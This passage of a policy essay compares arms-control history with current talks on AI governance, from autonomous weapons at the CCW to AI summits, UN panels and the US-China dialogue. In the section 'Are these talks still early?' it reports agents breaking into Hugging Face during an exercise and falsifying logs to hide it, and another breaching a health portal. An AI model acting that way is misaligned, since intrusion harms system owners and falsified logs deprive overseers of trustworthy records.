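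*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the best record of how the text changed in the closed meetings, though Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, and his account reflects that. Løvold reports that most states at first backed a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday, "protocol" became "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Around two on Saturday morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".

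That text no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its chief delegate reportedly told others that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The conference adopted the revised text by consensus.

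The experts will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report in 2028, recommending whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher who campaigns for a treaty, complaining that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

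The mandate has advanced, as Nakamitsu says, because the experts previously had to list the elements of an instrument and must now write one. But Russia and the United States can still take back anything they conceded, because either can block the recommendation in 2028.

According to the Dutch briefing, the experts at first treated autonomous weapons as a concern for the future. Activists quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* say that drones able to strike on their own have now appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet in large numbers.

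### The ban on blinding lasers

In October 1995, members of the same convention adopted a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before anyone had used one in battle. The protocol had 111 parties by May 2026.

Sweden and Switzerland had raised the idea of banning blinding lasers in the 1980s, and the ICRC then brought together eye doctors, psychologists and military specialists to establish what such lasers would do. Several countries had programmes. A Chinese company was advertising a portable blinding laser at arms fairs in 1995, and the American army was developing one that fitted on a rifle. The United States opposed a ban until September 1995, when the defense secretary, William Perry, announced a policy against weapons designed to blind. The army's rifle laser was cancelled the following month.

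The American government abandoned a weapon during negotiations on a rule against it, although campaigners and members of Congress had also pressured the Pentagon.

The ban covers lasers "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye as one of their combat functions. It allows lasers that measure distance or guide bombs, even if they sometimes blind someone by accident, and lasers that only dazzle. Armies valued these permitted lasers highly. The weapon they gave up had limited military use, and an enemy might copy it and use it against their own soldiers. People also find deliberate blinding especially cruel, and the injury is easy to picture.

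A blinding laser is also recognisable, because an engineer can learn a good deal about its purpose from its power, wavelength and aiming system. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, may be an ordinary drone with extra software, and a manufacturer could add or remove the autonomy in an update. A rule against it would have to govern how much a human decides, which an outsider can't see by looking at the drone. The rule would also cover functions that generals want, such as attacking when the enemy has jammed the radio link to the operator.

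A narrow ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be closer to the laser protocol than a rule covering every kind of autonomy would be. It would still be harder to agree on than the laser protocol, because soldiers are among the targets armies most want to hit, and harder to check, because the same drone might recognise either a tank or the person next to it.

### Does the consensus rule cause the deadlock?

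Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) quotes one of the group's directors, who blames years of stalemate on states "weaponizing" consensus. The rival view is that the talks have stalled because major powers do not want limits, and that these powers would ignore a treaty adopted without consensus.

The laser protocol counts against the simplest version of the first claim, since states adopted it under the same convention and the same rule. The cyber groups have also reached consensus repeatedly, though only on voluntary norms. States have also refused to negotiate on less novel weapons. In a UN record of the CCW's 2006 conference, South Korea's delegate regretted that members were not "really even willing to negotiate" on anti-vehicle mines.

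Votes in the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, support the second claim. Russia has opposed all four resolutions on autonomous weapons, and the United States has opposed the last two. In 2025, according to the UN, both joined Britain and France in voting against a text on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, which passed by 118 to 9. These votes suggest that the governments resist having other countries set the terms, but a vote against a text does not always mean that a government rejects the limit itself. Before the 2025 vote, the United States had joined China in saying that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

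The consensus rule still causes some problems of its own. Russia used it to delay a conference on autonomous weapons over the European Union's speaking rights. In 2025 the annual meeting of CCW members lasted 31 minutes and skipped its general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group. The rule also leads supporters to give up their own wording before anyone casts a veto, in the hope that one reluctant country will accept the text, and in November 2026 they gave up nearly all of it. Other governments with doubts can stay quiet and let Russia take the blame.

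States have taken a blocked text to another forum at least three times, and the results are a better test.

- **Nuclear tests, 1996.** India blocked a treaty banning all nuclear tests at the Conference on Disarmament. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty has still not entered into force, because 44 named countries, including India, must ratify it first.
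- **Landmines, 1997.** The CCW had agreed only to restrict anti-personnel mines, so Canada invited willing countries to negotiate a complete ban elsewhere. More than 160 joined, although several European countries near Russia have since withdrawn. The United States, Russia and China never joined.
- **The arms trade, 2013.** Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on arms exports at a UN conference. The General Assembly adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3, and it took effect the next year.

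The consensus rule made the most difference in 2013, when the treaty could work without the three objectors. Once its supporters could vote, they soon had a working agreement. The rule made less difference in 1996, because the treaty's own terms also let India block it. The landmine case falls in between. The ban did not bind the largest military powers, but many smaller armies destroyed their stocks, and American forces have hardly used such mines since 1991, even though the United States never joined.

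The objectors to a treaty on autonomous weapons include two of the leading developers, Russia and the United States, so the landmine ban is the nearest precedent. The CCW has no treaty text because it requires consensus, but even without that rule, neither country would be likely to accept a strong treaty. A treaty without them might still stop some countries from buying such weapons and make others embarrassed to use them. However, its members would have to accept limits that Russia did not, which would be difficult for Ukraine or Poland.

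Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now negotiate it outside the CCW. They would probably finish sooner and agree on a stronger text, but fewer of the major military powers would join. The Japanese government argued in 2024 for staying in the CCW because it wanted the rules to include countries with advanced technology. The recent votes suggest that its neighbours Russia and North Korea would not join a treaty negotiated without them.

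## International talks on advanced AI, 2023–2026

The CCW talks in Geneva deal with one military use of AI. Governments first met to discuss the most capable models, whatever their use, in November 2023, at a summit Britain held at Bletchley Park. By late 2026 they had held three more summits and set up two scientific panels, a United Nations forum and a dialogue between the United States and China. Most of these are still running and their archives are closed, so judgements about them have to be more tentative than judgements about the talks of the 1940s.

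### The summits

Delegates at Bletchley talked mainly about extreme risks. China attended and signed a declaration with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies that public bodies should help test new models.

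| Summit | Main subject | Who endorsed the main statement | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Extreme risks | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Plans for a scientific report and for public testing institutes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Safety promises from 16 companies |
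| Paris, February 2025 | Investment and public benefit | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | Pledges to invest about €109 billion in France |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access and development | About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | Pledges to invest more than $200 billion in India |

The companies' promises at Seoul were the most specific result of any summit. OpenAI, Google, China's Zhipu and 13 others said they would publish the levels of risk they considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. But each company sets its own levels, and no outside body can enforce them.

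The talks had moved away from safety by the Paris summit, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity instead. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the final statement. Britain wanted more in it about national security and how governance would work in practice. At the New Delhi summit, the Indian hosts concentrated on which countries could get computing power, data and models that work in their own languages. The United States signed this time, but the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

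The number of signatories tripled, but they agreed to less. The changes of host could explain this without the organisers having deliberately weakened the statements to gain signatures. The summits have no permanent staff or rules, so each host chooses the guests, the subject and even the name. Britain wanted a reputation for AI safety, France wanted data centres, and India wanted to speak for countries that had little of the technology. Many of those countries had a reasonable complaint about Bletchley, where a fairly small group had defined the problem as a future catastrophe when most of the world was still waiting for the benefits. Switzerland plans to hold the next summit in Geneva in 2027 and could bring the subject back to safety, but the host after that could change it again. A series of conferences like this isn't a pre-emptive forum, because it has no standing body that could keep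 working on one subject.

The first two summits led to something slightly more permanent, a network formed in November 2024 by the testing institutes of nine countries and the EU. China is not a member. The network has run joint tests of models, technical work that the summits never attempted. Britain and the United States have since dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes, which are now the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

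### Two scientific panels

The governments at Bletchley also asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead a review of the evidence on AI risks. About 100 experts contributed to the first full *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, and about 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated people to advise them. A second edition followed in February 2026 without the backing of the United States, which had supported the first.

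The report covers "general-purpose AI", which includes today's chatbots and would include AGI. It makes no policy recommendations. People often compare it with the UN climate panel's reports, whose summaries governments approve line by line. Bengio's writers, by contrast, had the final say over their own text. That control makes the report quicker to write and harder for a government to weaken, but also easier to ignore, because no government has committed itself to the findings.

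In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution A/RES/79/325, which created a scientific panel and a yearly forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to non-military matters. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. According to the United Nations (2026), the 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, and the panel's co-chairs are Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

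Bengio's two panels cover overlapping subjects, and a government could reasonably ask why it needs both. One answer is that the UN panel has a much broader political base. In 1958, both rivals asked the experts in Geneva to answer one question that their negotiators needed settled. Neither of Bengio's panels has such a request. They report to everybody, and no negotiation depends on their results.

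### The Global Dialogue

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first session of the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. No earlier talks on AI had involved so many countries. Governments, companies and campaign groups had sent more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Over half came from Asia and Africa, according to Aneja and Gupta (2026) in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

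The Dialogue cannot make rules. Its written result is a summary by the two co-chairs, which other delegations did not negotiate and which does not bind them. The organisers had set four themes: opportunities, unequal access, "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", and human rights. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* outlines four areas of emerging agreement that the co-chairs listed. In that outline, three areas match the themes of opportunities, access and human rights, but none matches the safety theme. The fourth area is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

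Aneja and Gupta of Digital Futures Lab, a research group, welcome the range of people involved but doubt that the discussion will produce results. They point out that researchers and campaigners had already documented most of the harms under discussion, and that the UN has no authority to turn the discussion into obligations. They also complain that the participants seldom named the companies and governments responsible for those harms, largely left out warfare and domestic surveillance, and mostly assumed that more access to AI is good for poor countries. They want the Dialogue to draw up disclosure requirements for frontier developers and enforceable red lines.

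The criticism of the agenda is persuasive, although the resolution had excluded military uses, so the participants could hardly have spent much time on warfare. Giving the Dialogue enforcement powers, as demanded, could have deterred governments from joining. The UN space committee attracted both superpowers partly because it could only make recommendations, and a Dialogue with the power to bind companies would have given the American government another reason to stay away.

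Aneja and Gupta describe the United States as outside the Dialogue or on its edge. When the Soviet Union boycotted the first space committee, it wanted more seats, which the General Assembly could grant. The Trump administration objects to global governance of AI as such, so changing the membership would probably not bring the United States back. The Dialogue's next session is due in New York in May 2027.

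### A Chinese organisation and unofficial talks

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai, to help countries share the technology and coordinate their rules. Its stated purposes are closer to the New Delhi agenda than to the Bletchley one. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Those countries would be natural members. An organisation with those purposes and members could be useful for providing training and equipment, but it would be poorly suited to reaching agreements with the United States.

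Scientists from China and the West have meanwhile been meeting without their governments. The best-known meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began in England in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit, and continued in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants have included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, and Andrew Yao, one of China's leading computer scientists. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed several "red lines", including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Two and a half years later, Amodei wanted a law to prevent something similar, recursive self-improvement.

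An older unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing has dealt with AI and national security since 2019. It's hard to know what any of these meetings have achieved. Historians can trace the black boxes of 1962 from a Pugwash meeting to a Soviet proposal, but they had decades to find the documents. Chinese scientists with official connections took part in both dialogues, so the ideas very likely reached officials, though the officials might have had the same ideas anyway.

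### The United States and China, from Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They did not hold a second round before President Biden left office, but in November 2024 he and President Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

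The United States and China returned to the subject in May 2026, when President Trump visited Beijing. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* records that the two presidents agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. That month the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a "step function" improvement in AI, which he saw in Anthropic's Mythos model and expected from Google and OpenAI. His department was helping the 11 largest American banks fix weaknesses in their software. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he did not think there would be any talks if China were ahead in AI.

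Chinese state media and commentators gave the opposite explanation, according to Asia Times. They said the Trump administration had asked for talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. At least one side was wrong about the other's motives, but the disagreement may have done no harm, because each government could tell its public that it was negotiating from strength.

The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the planned meeting as the first dialogue on AI between the two countries under the Trump administration. The meeting took place as part of trade consultations, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", wording that diplomats usually use for polite disagreement.

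At a three-day summit in Washington in late September, the US and Chinese governments agreed on a continuing dialogue and an incident channel. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls the dialogue the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and gives its purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The Americans promised another exchange by November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that China's government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

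These are confidence-building measures, and neither country gave up anything for them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology interviewed by the American broadcaster VOA, thinks an incident channel would first require each government to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, because a government cannot pass on a warning it never received. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. Triolo expects the channel to last through periods of tension only if both sides can protect the sensitive information they send through it.

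Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, told a panel that the modest results in September might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He still thought the dialogue could help each government understand the risks. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought the realistic aim was just to start discussing how each country sees those risks. Even holding a second meeting was progress compared with May 2024.

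### November 2026

Bessent described the American plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. This went beyond the commitments in the fact sheet. Testing methods are a good early subject because a government can explain how it checks a model for dangerous abilities without handing over the model. The subject is also delicate, because a reader can learn something about building cyber weapons from a detailed test for them. Bessent added that nobody should have any illusions about the differences between the two countries.

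Six days later the American Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The rule applies to data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power, which had let them use chips they could not buy. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

The United States tightened its limits on China's compute three days before the presidents met to discuss the dangers of AI. The limits and the talks are consistent if one accepts Bessent's reasoning in May that the American lead makes the talks possible. To Beijing, they may look more like Baruch's proposal of 1946, in which the country that was ahead wanted the other side's cooperation while keeping its advantage. The comparison is only partly fair, because the United States has not asked China to stop developing AI or to admit inspectors.

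Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific countries. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a very warm meeting that left the disputes over chips unresolved. The two governments' accounts of what they agreed about AI are compatible but differ a good deal in emphasis.

| Point | American accounts | Chinese account |
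|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence" |
| Main result | Trump: "joint guardrails" to come | Xi: more communication and coordination on safety risks |
| Human control | Bessent: humans involved in all major military decisions | Xi: AI should always remain under human control |
| Chips | Bessent: the right restrictions are in place | Both ministries opposed the new rule |

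The Chinese column comes from Global Times (2026), a state newspaper that relied on the official Xinhua agency. It presents human control as something Xi called for and doesn't mention military decisions or guardrails. Trump announced the guardrails at the White House the next day. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he gave no details about their content or the timing of negotiations. In September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails, so his position had changed, perhaps because of a series of domestic technology outages that had led him to replace his cyber director.

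BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says both leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails". That phrase is not in Trump's remarks as KJZZ quotes them or in the Xinhua account, so it is best treated as unconfirmed. If the phrase is accurate, "minimum" would suggest that the two sides had already started to discuss a list of particular rules.

Bessent made the most concrete claim. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he said on television on 20 November that both presidents wanted no major military operation to start without human involvement. If China confirms this, it would extend the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons, but it would still leave a lot out. For example, a drone that chooses its own targets usually does so within an operation that a commander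 has ordered, which would satisfy Bessent's formula. On the day he spoke, the conference on autonomous weapons was ending in Geneva, where the United States had proposed a non-binding document.

It is unclear whether officials have held a working session of the new dialogue since September. The White House had promised the "next exchange" by November, which implies that it counted the September talks as the first. The Korea Times took the next exchange to mean the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, and VOA expected a round of talks around the same time. On 12 November, Shi and Liu (2026) wrote in a Xinhua report, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, that the two countries were still establishing the dialogue. Neither Global Times nor AsiaOne describes a separate session of officials in Shenzhen. By contrast, China's commerce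 ministry announced that the Board of Trade, which the presidents set up this year to discuss tariffs, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. enikos.gr's *G20*, a Greek report, says that Trump is likely to meet Xi again there, and that he does not expect President Putin to come. If the G20 took up AI safety, it would be a ready-made minilateral forum, since its members include the United States, China, the EU and India. But the hosts seem to have little interest in that. At the start of July, Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported, citing unnamed sources, that the United States had hollowed out the agenda. Trump and Xi also have tariff cuts to settle before a trade truce expires on 10 January.

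### Whose agenda names AGI?

The table below puts the forums side by side.

| Forum | Members | Name for its subject | Output | Power over members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | "Frontier AI" at first, later "AI" | Voluntary statements | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Experts, with advisers from about 30 countries | "General-purpose AI" | A yearly report | None |
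| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | "AI" | A yearly report | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, though the United States stayed away | "AI" | A summary by the co-chairs | None |
| China's proposed organisation | Open to other countries | "AI" | Cooperation and training | Undecided |
| Scientists' dialogues | Invited individuals | Advanced AI, including systems that could escape control | Statements | None |
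| US-China dialogue | Two governments | "Super intelligence" in Washington, "AI" in Beijing | An incident channel, so far only agreed | None |

No official forum has AGI on its agenda by name. The American title for the dialogue with China refers to "super intelligence", a term that under Trump's order also covers ordinary chatbots. BigGo Finance reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence with great interest but did not define it.

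The one proposal that names AGI came from the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents. In 2025 the Council received a report from an expert panel led by Jerome Glenn, head of the Millennium Project, a futurist organisation. The panel, which included Bengio, the US-based computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Chinese AI policy specialist Xue Lan, asked the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI. Glenn repeats the request in *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (Club of Rome, 2025). He says the session should discuss an observatory to track progress and give early warnings, a certification system for safe AGI, a framework treaty, and a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency.

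Glenn's main argument for a separate session is that AGI would bring a new kind of risk. Earlier technologies mostly did harm when people misused them, whereas AGI might do harm without anyone intending it. He thinks a general discussion of AI will keep missing this, and the four themes in Geneva somewhat support him. He weakens his case by calling a loss of human control "inevitable" without regulation, which nobody can know. He also cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction from uncontrolled AI, but only 162 people answered that question.

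Diplomats have reasons to prefer the broader subject. They would have to agree on a definition of AGI before holding a session on it, and companies and academics haven't agreed on one. A minister whose country has few data centres may also consider such a session a poor use of the Assembly's time, since there is no agreement that AGI exists.

About three months after the report, the Assembly passed the resolution that set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, but neither mandate singles out AGI. In November 2025, Glenn was still asking for the special session "as soon as possible". The Council of Presidents could not call one itself. Under the UN Charter, a special session needs a request from the Security Council or a majority of members, so the experts needed a government to take up their proposal and persuade about a hundred others.

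### Are these talks still early?

Real incidents occurred before the talks on AI accidents could begin. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. According to VOA, Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal. Officials designing the incident channel therefore have real events to study, as the diplomats of 1946 did. Zaidi and Dafoe had worried that there might be no clear demonstration of AI's dangers in advance, and the Hugging Face breach was at least a small one. The breach did not prompt the US-China talks, which Trump and Xi had agreed to hold two months earlier, but it may have helped to determine what the talks produced.

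Whether talks on AGI are early depends on how AGI is defined and what "early" means. If Huang was right in September, every forum in the table is late. If the event to prevent is the recursive self-improvement Amodei describes, they are all early, though perhaps not by much.

The race between the two leading countries is also undecided. An undecided race helped the superpowers give up territorial claims on the Moon, but McGuire sees the present contest as an obstacle to agreement, because the United States is ahead and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Two governments have less reason to bargain when each expects to win than when each expects to lose. Bessent said after Shenzhen that China's own chips were probably many years behind, and a negotiator who believes that will not offer much.

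The last sense of "early", before a technology becomes widespread, may not help with AGI. Nuclear weapons were still rare when states agreed on the non-proliferation treaty. But a company that builds AGI would probably sell access to it soon afterwards, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, and other developers would try to copy it. If governments wait until they agree that AGI exists, it could already be in use in most of their countries.

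## Why some of these talks succeeded and others stalled

The table compares the cases, including the time from the first meeting on each subject to the first rule the participants agreed on, whether binding or voluntary. Where they agreed on no rule, the time runs to early December 2026 or to the end of the talks.

| Talks and first meeting | Timing | Convener | Members | Agenda | Decision rule | Verification | Result | Years to first rule |
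|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Before a rival had it | UN | 12 states | Broad | Majority, then Security Council veto | Proposed, never agreed | No rule | None in 5.6 |
| IAEA, 1955 | Before it was widespread | United States | 8 states, then 12 | Narrow | Two-thirds to amend the draft | Inspectors at assisted projects | Treaty | 1.7 |
| Test ban, 1958 | Before it was widespread | United States and Soviet Union | 8 states, later 3 | Narrow | All must agree | Each side's own instruments | Treaty | 5.1 |
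| Outer space, 1959 | Before anyone reached the Moon | UN | 18 states, later 28 | Broad on law, narrow on weapons | Consensus | Each side's own intelligence | Principles, then treaty | 2.6 (treaty 7.7) |
| Biological weapons ban, 1968 | Before genetic engineering | Britain | 18 states, later 26 | Narrow | Consensus | None | Treaty | 3.7 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Before products were on sale | Scientists | People from 13 countries | Narrow | Show of hands | None at first | Voluntary rules, then grant conditions | Under 0.1 |
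| Blinding lasers, 1989 | Before use in battle | Red Cross | Experts, then treaty members | Very narrow | Consensus | None | Treaty | 6.3 |
| Biological inspections, 1992 | 20 years after the ban | Treaty members | All members | Narrow at first | Consensus | The subject of the talks | No rule | None in 34 |
| Cyber operations, 2004 | Before it was widespread | UN | 15 experts, later all states | Broad | Consensus | None | Principle, then voluntary norms | 8.9 (norms 11) |
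| Autonomous weapons, 2014 | Before it was widespread | Treaty members | All members | Broad | Consensus | None | Voluntary principles | 5.3 |
| Heritable editing, 2015 | Before the first births | Science academies | Invited experts | Narrow | Organisers' statement | None | Voluntary norm | Under 0.1 |
| AI summits, 2023 | Before AGI, though some dispute that | Host governments | 28 states and the EU at first | Broad | Voluntary signature | None | Voluntary statements | Under 0.1 |
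| US-China AI talks, 2024 | Before AGI, though some dispute that | The two governments | 2 states | Narrow so far | Both must agree | None | Incident channel | 2.4 |
| Mirror life, 2025 | Before it exists | Scientists | Invited experts | Narrow | None in common | None, though some funders refuse grants | No common rule | None in 1.8 |

People can agree on a voluntary statement in a few days. The five treaties took between 1.7 and 7.7 years, with a median of 5.1. That median excludes the four talks in which some members wanted a binding rule and never got one: atomic energy, biological inspections, cyber operations and autonomous weapons. Including them raises the median to 7.7 years.

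### Five explanations

Starting early does not consistently explain which talks succeeded, though advocates of a pre-emptive forum would like it to. It fits the agreements on blinding lasers, gene-splicing and the Moon clauses of the space treaty, where people gave up things that few of them had yet. It also fits the talks on biological inspections, which came late and stalled. But the atomic talks of 1946 failed while only the United States had the bomb, and the IAEA and test-ban talks succeeded after the Soviet Union had caught up. The ban on biological weapons came decades after armies first made them. Talks on cyber operations and autonomous weapons started early and have produced only voluntary texts. The 2015 statement on heritable editing came three years before the first edited children were born and did not prevent it. Mirror life will be the best test, but those talks have barely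 begun, and the AI talks are also too recent to count.

Talks with narrow agendas have generally done better. The IAEA's founders, the test-ban negotiators, the biologists at Asilomar and the drafters of the biological weapons ban and the blinding-laser protocol all set aside the harder part of their subject. The space treaty covered other subjects too, but its weapons provisions were narrow. The talks on atomic energy, cyber operations and autonomous weapons had broad agendas, as did the AI summits, which have produced only statements. There are two exceptions. The talks on heritable editing had a narrow agenda, but a scientist ignored the result, and the talks on biological inspections stalled even though they began with a single technical question. Narrow agendas also may not have caused the successes. Negotiators usually narrow an agenda by removing whatever a powerful country refuses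 to give up, so a narrow agenda may only show that they had already found out what was possible.

Talks between states almost always succeeded when the leading powers agreed and stalled when they didn't. The Americans and Soviets agreed on the IAEA, the partial test ban, outer space and the ban on germ weapons, but disagreed in 1946. The United States dropped its opposition to a laser ban weeks before the protocol was adopted. It rejected biological inspections in 2001, and both the United States and Russia now oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons. The cyber experts produced reports only when the major powers agreed. The US-China incident channel also fits this pattern. The AI summits fit less well, because the number of signatories hasn't depended on both powers signing, and the pattern does little to explain the biologists' meetings.

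A treaty that binds the great powers obviously needs their consent, but they mostly had not agreed before the talks began. The Soviets first dismissed the IAEA, and Khrushchev twice turned down a partial test ban before accepting one. A forum can therefore be worth opening before the leading powers agree, provided something might later change their minds.

The feasibility of verification only partly explains which talks led to agreements. It is consistent with the success of the talks on the IAEA, the partial test ban and the space treaty, and with the failure of those on atomic energy, cyber operations and autonomous weapons. But governments banned germ weapons and blinding lasers without any inspections, and the scientists' rules on DNA and embryos had none either. Practice visits suggested that some biological inspections were workable, yet states still have not agreed on them. For mirror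 life and the AI talks, nobody has yet proposed a rule specific enough to test this explanation.

A recent, visible disaster is the weakest of the five factors. Fallout and the Cuban missile crisis probably helped the test ban, but the atomic talks failed despite Hiroshima. The IAEA, the space treaty, the biological ban, the DNA rules and the laser protocol were all agreed without a comparable disaster. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in the autumn of 2001, yet that December the United States tried to end the talks on biological inspections. The cyber experts failed to agree in June 2017, the same month as the NotPetya attack. The birth of gene-edited children led to a tougher Chinese law but no international one. Autonomous weapons and mirror life don't test the idea, because neither has had a single defining disaster. The Hugging Face breach came too late to have started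 the AI talks.

A sixth explanation, the availability of substitutes, fits the treaties better than most of these. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that has no ready substitute. When the superpowers gave up atmospheric tests, orbiting bombs and germ weapons, they still had underground tests, ground-based missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1946 nothing could replace the bomb. If AGI is as useful as its developers claim, it will not have a substitute either, which makes the great powers less likely to renounce it.

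### Monitoring that reassures one side and endangers the other

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often prefer a deal that gives each the same bargaining position for less money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom make such deals because inspections thorough enough to detect cheating would also reveal other things a country wants to hide. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, but a country with nothing else to hide could remove that fear by letting its rival look everywhere.

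In their model, one country may secretly arm and the other watches. Leaving out a discount for future gains, the first country keeps its promise if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the saving that the deal creates, which a cheat would lose if caught. G is what the new weapon would gain the cheat, compared with being caught, and k is the cost of the programme. Suppose λ is 0.2, S is 20, k is 2 and G is 60. Monitors then need a 37.5 percent chance of catching the cheat. If G is 90 instead, they need a 75 percent chance.

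That minimum is the transparency requirement. The security requirement sets a maximum, because inspectors looking for a banned weapon may also learn where their own country should aim its weapons. Above that maximum, the inspecting country would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. If the maximum were 50 percent in the example, the two countries could limit the first weapon but not the second.

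This gives three possible outcomes. When spies and satellites can see enough, countries can make a "closed" deal without inspectors. When they can't, countries need an "open" deal with inspections. If those inspections would reveal too many other secrets, there is no deal.

Naval talks produced treaties in 1922 and 1930. Battleships took years to build, usually in plain view, so governments could count them without inspectors. The same governments could not agree on limits for armies and aircraft, because a factory could switch from making civilian planes to making bombers. France wanted inspections, but Britain feared they would reveal how low its stocks had fallen. In Iraq after 1991, the office that hid weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to have overthrown. He obstructed inspections of his palaces even after he had suspended the programmes,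 and American officials took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy. The Americans first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final treaty allowed intrusive inspections at far fewer places. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

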